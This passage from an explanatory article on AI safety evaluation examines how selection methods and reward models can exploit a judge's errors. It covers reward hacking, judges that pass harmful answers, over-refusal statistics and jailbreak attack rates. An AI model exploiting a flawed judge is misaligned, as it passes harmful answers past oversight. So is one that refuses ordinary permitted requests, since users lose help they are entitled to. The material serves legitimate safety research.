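Taking a majority vote among five judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same correct answers. The two chatbots trained on the vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Overall figures didn't reveal the problem, because the judges changed which questions the chatbots refused but hardly changed how many. Per 100 new questions, chatbots trained with a judge refused 25.5 that they had known the answer to, compared with 26.6 for chatbots whose grader rejected answers at random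 often enough to produce as many refusals.

The judges' mistakes about single answers carried over to new questions much less. On training questions, a judge accepted its own chatbot's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. If the same holds for safety, wrongly passing a single answer would do less lasting damage than consistently marking down answers to, say, medical questions.

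Yue and Vance recommend testing the judge before training. The developer gives it answers that the untrained chatbot produces consistently, or a sample known to be right, and counts the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the chatbot will probably stop giving them.

Nobody has shown the same effect with safety refusals. As a first step, the researchers had two judges score answers to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories. The judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate in any category, so the task couldn't test the effect, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot on it. The experiments also used short factual answers and a strong KL penalty, and longer answers may behave differently.

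### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

A judge that rewards refusal has to guess what the user intends. OpenAI trained o3 to comply or refuse based on such guesses. The model gave full technical details when asked how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same details.

OpenAI's safe-completion training judges what the answer contains. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and defines the reward as

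reward = *s* × *h*.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the reward is the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the risk and suggests a safe alternative might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Full instructions might score 0 and 1, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal is therefore never the best choice if the chatbot can say something both safe and useful.

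This design relies heavily on the safety score. If the judge mistakenly gave the dangerous instructions a safety score of 0.7, their reward would be 0.7, higher than even the good refusal's. A judge that gave every refusal full marks would still have ranked the refusals above the dangerous instructions.

To isolate the effect of the reward, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, sampling four answers per prompt and using another model to grade them. Safe-completion training improved safety on requests with unclear intent and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Safe answers to malicious requests became over one point more helpful on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered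 warnings and alternatives instead of flatly refusing.

Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal activity. One would expect this if the judge sometimes scored partly harmful answers too generously, although the researchers didn't establish the cause. They think the extra failures were probably less serious, since the remaining unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than those from the model trained to refuse.

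Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grader. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they judged 90% of answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower with safe completion. Reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. Since the two models differed only in their safety training, this is good evidence that a judge can stop rewarding flat refusals without making the chatbot less safe overall.

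### Are cautious chatbots safer?

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones, so the more cautious models were not generally safer. These are some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
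|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused four in ten harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, so a model of this size can avoid most unsafe answers without refusing many harmless requests.

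The correlation is imprecise because it comes from only 21 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The unsafe rates also depend on the grader. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and the judges' ratings matched closely on needless refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance.

Making one chatbot more cautious can affect its safety even when the correlation across models is near zero. In the OpenAI experiments, human safety ratings made the same chatbot both safer and more likely to refuse. But models also differ in how well they recognise harm, and those differences can hide the tradeoff within each model. Refusal rate is therefore a poor way to compare the safety of different chatbots. Feng and colleagues found that guard classifiers can also mistake the wording of a refusal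 for a sign of safety.

Models also refuse harmless prompts more often on some subjects than on others. On ToxiGen, a test set of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. Another model, Airavata, gave harmful answers to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model in the study.

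## How can selection be kept from exploiting the judge's errors?

Best-of-*n* always returns the top-scoring answer, even when its lead is tiny. Soft best-of-*n* gives the judge less control. The program draws and scores *n* answers as usual, then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Answer *i* wins with probability

e^(*rᵢ*/*T*) / (e^(*r*₁/*T*) + … + e^(*rₙ*/*T*)),

where *rᵢ* is its score and *T* is a setting called the temperature. At a very high temperature, all *n* answers have almost the same chance. As the temperature approaches zero, the method turns into ordinary best-of-*n*.

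Of the four earlier answers about the neighbour's email account, a sound judge gives the password advice a low score of 0.4, while a judge that overrates apologies gives it 2.8, the top score. The table shows each answer's chance of selection at two temperatures.

| Answer | Sound judge, *T* = 1 | Sound judge, *T* = 0.2 | Biased judge, *T* = 1 | Biased judge, *T* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal (score 1.9) | 30.5% | 2.9% | 18.1% | 0.8% |
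| Refusal with recovery advice (2.6) | 61.4% | 97.1% | 36.5% | 26.7% |
| Apology, then password advice (0.4 or 2.8) | 6.8% | below 0.01% | 44.6% | 72.5% |
| Phishing message (−1.3) | 1.2% | below 0.01% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |

With the sound judge, best-of-4 never returns a harmful answer here, while selecting at a temperature of 1 returns one about 8% of the time. With the biased judge, best-of-4 always returns the harmful password advice, and selecting at a temperature of 1 lowers the chance of a harmful answer to 45%. If the judge makes this mistake on more than about 13% of such requests, selecting at a temperature of 1 returns fewer harmful answers overall.

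The formula depends on the gaps between scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. A temperature that suits one reward model may be far too high or too low for another. Soft selection helped in the robot simulations with faulty judges. But constrained pessimistic sampling, which limits the top answer's advantage in a different way, did worse than plain selection when the ranker was good.

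### Setting *n* or the temperature with trusted labels

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, finds a setting from a sample of answers that have both a judge's score and a trusted score. The trusted scores can come from a stronger model that costs too much for everyday use. The program replaces the judge's scores with percentiles from 0 to 1, which puts all judges on the same scale, and looks for the setting at which the average trusted score stops rising. For best-of-*n* it solves

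∫₀¹ *t*(*u*) (1 + *n* log *u*) *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0,

where *t*(*u*) is the trusted score of an answer at percentile *u*. The left side is the slope of the average trusted score as *n* grows. For soft best-of-*n*, the program keeps *n* fixed and lowers the temperature for as long as higher percentiles go with higher trusted scores among the answers likely to win.

In the earlier example of a judge that ranks a harmful 1% of answers above everything else, the slope reaches zero at about 2.3 draws. HedgeTune would round this to 2, the best choice, which gives an unsafe rate of 2.8%.

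The developer pays for the labels once, and the method adds no computation to each request. But it can correct only errors that appear in the labelled sample. A random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of including none from that harmful 1%, and HedgeTune would then have no basis for limiting *n*.

It also searches for a single turning point, relying on a theorem that doesn't hold in general for best-of-*n*. The same labels are enough to estimate the curve at every *n*, so plotting the curve is safer than solving for one point.

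In the experiment with a deliberately damaged judge, reversing the scores of just the top 5% of answers made the choice of temperature matter. From about 50 draws onwards, soft selection at the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer. With small reward models trained on partly wrong labels, a well-chosen temperature reached the peak in true quality and avoided the later fall. Some of these reward models gave scores that were always at odds with the true score, and the best setting for them was to ignore their scores and pick at random.

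The paper's other proposal, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and uses the result as *n*. The developer tunes only the distribution's average. If the judge's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that could give the same average score.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach penalizes answers that look unlike those the judge usually handles. Yu and colleagues call their version caution. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each answer at some layer. The predictor learns from the sampling model's typical answers, so it tends to do badly on unusual ones. The program subtracts a multiple of the predictor's squared error from each answer's reward and selects the answer with the highest result.

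Training the predictor takes prompts and sampled answers but no human labels. At run time, each answer needs two extra network passes, which together take about as much compute as scoring the answer a second time.

They trained the predictor only on prompts from GSM8K, the grade-school maths set, then tested it on all three sets from their earlier comparison. These are the accuracies with 512 draws.

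| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on every set, but even with it, accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell 7.5 points from its peak. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best, so the reward model made selection worse there.

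Some of the gain on GSM8K must come from formatting, because familiar answers put the final number where the marking program looks for it. The short, correct solution that the reward model had ranked 976th out of 1,000 moved to first place, and the long, wrong one about laundry dropped to 996th.

After the researchers put both scores on the same scale, accuracy with 512 draws stayed between 80% and 81% for penalty weights from 0.6 to 1, so the exact weight mattered little in that range. Surprisingly, predictors that copied the reward model more accurately tended to select worse answers. They had also learned to copy it on unusual answers, so their error was a weaker sign that an answer was unusual.

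Yu and colleagues expect caution to also work for safety, but they tested it only on reasoning tasks. It could easily backfire against a jailbreak. When nine in ten answers comply with a harmful request, as in the SAFFRON-1 test without a defence, a predictor trained on those answers would treat a refusal as unfamiliar. Training it on known safe answers might avoid this, although a harmful answer in the same style could still look familiar.

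### Combining several judges

Averaging the scores of several reward models is an older idea, which Coste, Anwar and colleagues supported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Its main limitation is that it reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported the same year in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

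How much averaging helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors each have variance *v*, and every pair of judges has an error correlation of *c*, the variance of the average error is

*v*(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*).

The second term shrinks as the developer adds judges, but the first doesn't.

The earlier judge, whose noise has nine times the variance of true quality, picks an answer from 16 that is 0.56 standard deviations better than a random one. Averaging nine such judges with independent errors raises this to 1.25. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine judges raise it only to 0.72, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 0.75. A bias that all the judges share is worse still, because averaging does not reduce it.

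Safety judges seem to share many errors. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed half of the harmful answers that Jev had also confidently passed, and training on a majority vote among five strict judges still led chatbots to refuse questions they could answer. Judges from different developers, trained on different data, will probably work better than several copies of one model, but the developer still has to check how often they make the same errors.

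A program can also use the lowest score instead of the average, so that a very low score from any one judge keeps an answer from being selected. This protects against a harmful answer that some of the judges mistakenly score highly. On harmless requests, though, the strictest judge's low scores can rule out helpful answers, which could increase needless refusals. Either way, an ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring by the number of judges, while the compute needed to generate answers stays the same.

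### Returning none of the answers

None of these methods helps if every sampled answer is bad. With the reward model that Rho and Lee propose, whose zero marks the boundary of an acceptable answer, the program can return none of them. With *J* answers on offer, the model's probability that a person picks answer *i* is

e^*rᵢ* / (1 + e^*r*₁ + … + e^*r*_*J*),

and the 1 stands for rejecting them all. A person shown a single answer with a score of 0 would accept it half the time, and one with a score of 2, 88% of the time.

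The cutoff of zero is only meaningful if the training data keeps the true proportion of rejections. If a developer throws away half of the rejections to balance the data, every score rises by log 2, about 0.69. An answer that should score −0.5 then scores 0.19 and passes. Rho and Lee warn against this rebalancing, which developers often use for other classifiers.

Their selection method splits the sampling budget into small batches. Instead of drawing 32 answers at once, the program might draw eight, check whether the best one clears a threshold, and draw another eight only if it doesn't. If no batch contains an acceptable answer, the program can return nothing or pass the conversation to a person.

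A strict threshold reduced unacceptable answers by 70% on film-review sentiment, and a version tuned for speed was 22% faster on average than ordinary best-of-*n*. Raising *n* from 1 to 32 more than doubled the number of unacceptable answers that ordinary best-of-*n* accepted.

As with filter-and-resample, each extra batch gives the judge another chance to pass a harmful answer, so a developer who cares about safety should stop sampling early and accept that more requests will go unanswered.

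### Is best-of-*n* itself the problem?

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about whether developers need to replace best-of-*n*, but the results are compatible because the papers measure success differently. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-*n* can fall short of the best possible method even with an ideal *n*. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor.

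Huang and colleagues measure average true quality. Let ε² be the average squared gap between the judge's score and true quality over the sampling model's ordinary answers. Best-of-*n* makes no answer more than *n* times as likely, so the average squared gap over selected answers is at most *n*ε², and the average gap is at most ε√*n*. The paper compares best-of-*n* with a better model that the developer would like to match. If quality runs from 0 to 1, best-of-*n* falls short of that model by at most about

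*C*/*n* + ε√*n*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. *C* measures how much the better model relies on answers that the sampling model rarely gives. It equals 1 if the two models are identical.

More draws shrink the first term because good answers are more likely to appear, but they increase the second because the judge's errors matter more. With *C* = 5 and ε = 0.01, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.15 at 100 draws. At 10,000 draws it exceeds 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

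A better proof could not lower the bound much, because for any large enough *n* there are cases where the loss is about ε√*n*. For example, a judge that overrates 1% of answers by 0.1 and is right about the rest also has an ε of 0.01. If it ranks those answers first, best-of-100 picks one of them 63% of the time.

An alternative, inference-time pessimism, weights answers by the same rule as constrained pessimistic sampling, with β again controlling caution, but has no safety filter. It first uses a sample of scored answers to estimate λ, the score below which an answer cannot be selected. It then goes through answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts.

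This rule gives the best trade-off between the judge's score and the χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability far more heavily than KL divergence does. If the range of scores is ten times β, no answer becomes more than about 11 times as likely, whereas the corresponding rule for KL divergence can make an answer about 22,000 times as likely.

Once there are enough draws, the method's guaranteed loss is at most about

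ε√*C* + β*C* + ε²/β,

which doesn't contain *n*. With the same *C* and ε as before, the best β gives 0.067 instead of 0.15, although the missing constants make this only a rough comparison. It takes a few hundred draws, and finding the best β requires knowing *C* and ε. True quality can still fall as *n* grows, but not below the guarantee.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K using 8,192 responses sampled from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The figures are percentage improvements in accuracy over a single answer.

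| Reward model | Best-of-*n* | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-based, 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method prevented a loss with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two largest. The comparison also favours the method, because the researchers tuned β but left *n* at 8,192. Sriraman and Block report that best-of-*n* with a tuned *n* mostly did better in these experiments, either by being more accurate or by needing fewer draws.

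### Average quality or win rate

Sriraman and Block measure win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the sampling model, with ties counted as half. They measure the judge's error as the share of pairs it ranks differently from the truth. They argue that this suits reward models better than squared error does, because reward models learn from comparisons and the size of their scores has no fixed meaning. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-*n* selects.

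If the judge misranks a share *e* of pairs, best-of-*n* amplifies the effect of its mistakes on win rate to at most about *n·e*. This bound still grows with *n*, so both papers conclude that drawing too many samples can do harm. But Sriraman and Block prove that every other method has nearly the same worst-case loss as best-of-*n* with the best *n*.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
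|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | Win rate against the sampling model |
| Measure of the judge's error | Average squared gap in score | Share of misranked pairs |
| Best-of-*n* with the best *n* | Can fall well short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-*n* with too large an *n* | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Rare, extremely good answers explain the difference. An answer better than 99% of the model's answers wins 99% of comparisons with them, so even the best possible answer can raise the win rate by only one more percentage point. Missing a few of these rare answers can therefore greatly reduce average quality but hardly changes the win rate.

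The same property is a problem for safety because it hides how severe a harm is. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are equally acceptable, 9% are rude and 1% help someone build a weapon. An acceptable answer wins 55% of comparisons with another answer sampled from the model, a rude one 5.5% and the weapon advice 0.5%. By this measure, replacing an acceptable answer with a rude one is nearly ten times as bad as replacing a rude one with weapon advice. Average quality can reflect the difference in severity if the developer gives dangerous answers a low enough value.

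If each answer counts only as safe or unsafe, the two measures agree, because cutting the unsafe rate by one percentage point raises the win rate by exactly half a point. Huang and colleagues find that best-of-*n* is near-optimal in this case if the developer chooses *n* well. So a developer who only wants a lower unsafe rate has little theoretical reason to switch methods.

However, the win-rate guarantee is weak for judges with finely graded scores. At an unsafe rate of 10%, 82% of pairs contain two safe or two unsafe answers, which count as true ties. A judge that gives every answer a different score breaks all of those ties, and each one adds half an error. Even if it ranked every safe answer above every unsafe one, its *e* would be 0.41 and the guarantee would be uninformative.

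Sriraman and Block also offer a variant whose guarantee doesn't worsen as *n* grows. The developer chooses a number *M*, and the program picks one answer at random from the top-scoring 1/*M*. With *M* = 16 and 1,024 answers, it picks one of the top 64. Sriraman and Block prove that inference-time pessimism can do arbitrarily worse than this variant on win rate.

Removing the decline doesn't necessarily make the result safe. If the judge ranks a harmful 1% of answers first, those answers make up 16% of the top sixteenth, so with *M* = 16 the variant settles at an unsafe rate of 16%, compared with 15% for best-of-16 and 10% for a single answer. With *M* = 2, the variant's rate is 2%. The developer still has to choose *M* carefully. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-*n* to remain the usual choice when a decline at large *n* isn't a concern.

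### Limits on a learned cost

Some methods score helpfulness with a reward model and harm with a separate cost model, and the developer sets a limit on the total cost. The Lagrangian method, a common way to combine the two scores, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the helpfulness score.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Total, multiplier 0.2 | Total, multiplier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
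| B | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

Answer A is the most helpful within the limit. A multiplier of 0.2 selects C, which breaks the limit, and a multiplier of 0.5 selects B, which is needlessly cautious. Any multiplier between about 0.33 and 0.44 would select A, but another prompt might need a different multiplier.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, a form of beam search that enforces the limit directly. As the chatbot writes, InferenceGuard subtracts a harm score for each new piece of text from a budget, and any answer that uses up the budget gets a very large penalty. A small network, trained on the chatbot's internal state, predicts whether a partial answer will finish within the budget and how helpful it will be.

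The paper proves that an ideal version of this search stays within the budget with probability one if some way of answering can. The real search only approximates the ideal one. On test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, it stayed within the budget for 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% of answers from Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training. The Lagrangian versions of the competing methods all exceeded the budget on some prompts and were too cautious with answers that were already safe.

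Both the guarantee and the reported safety rates refer to the learned cost. The same cost model guided the search and measured the results, so a 100% safety rate means that no answer's learned cost was over budget. If the model assigns a cost of 3, which is within budget, to working instructions for a weapon, the method can return them every time without breaking its guarantee. A more thorough search might find such answers more often, because it looks for the most helpful text with a learned cost within budget.

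It is therefore still unknown how often answers within the budget are actually harmful. Finding out requires an independent check, such as having people label a sample of the returned answers. If 300 randomly chosen answers include no harmful ones, the true rate is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to similar prompts and the same search settings. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, so these results don't cover prompts written to deceive the chatbot.

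### Checks before raising *n*

Before increasing *n*, a developer should have trusted people label answers that the judge would select at the new setting. At a large *n*, many of these come from the top 1% of the judge's ranking, and a random sample of 500 answers would include only about five from that group. It is better to run the selection on a few hundred prompts at both the old and the new *n*, and have people label the selected answers without knowing which *n* produced them.

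Small increases in harm take many labels to detect. If the unsafe rate rises from 2% to 4%, an evaluation needs roughly 1,100 labelled answers at each setting to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

A second judge from another developer can score far more of the selected responses than people can. If the first judge's average score keeps rising with *n* while the second's falls, selection is probably exploiting an error in the first. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence that selection isn't exploiting an error, because both may share it. The developer should therefore first use the human labels to count how many harmful answers both judges miss.

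The developer should also measure attack success on harmful requests and needless refusals on harmless ones at both settings, using a grader that took no part in the selection. Averages can hide a rise in either rate on one subject, such as medicine or weapons, so it helps to report both rates for each subject.
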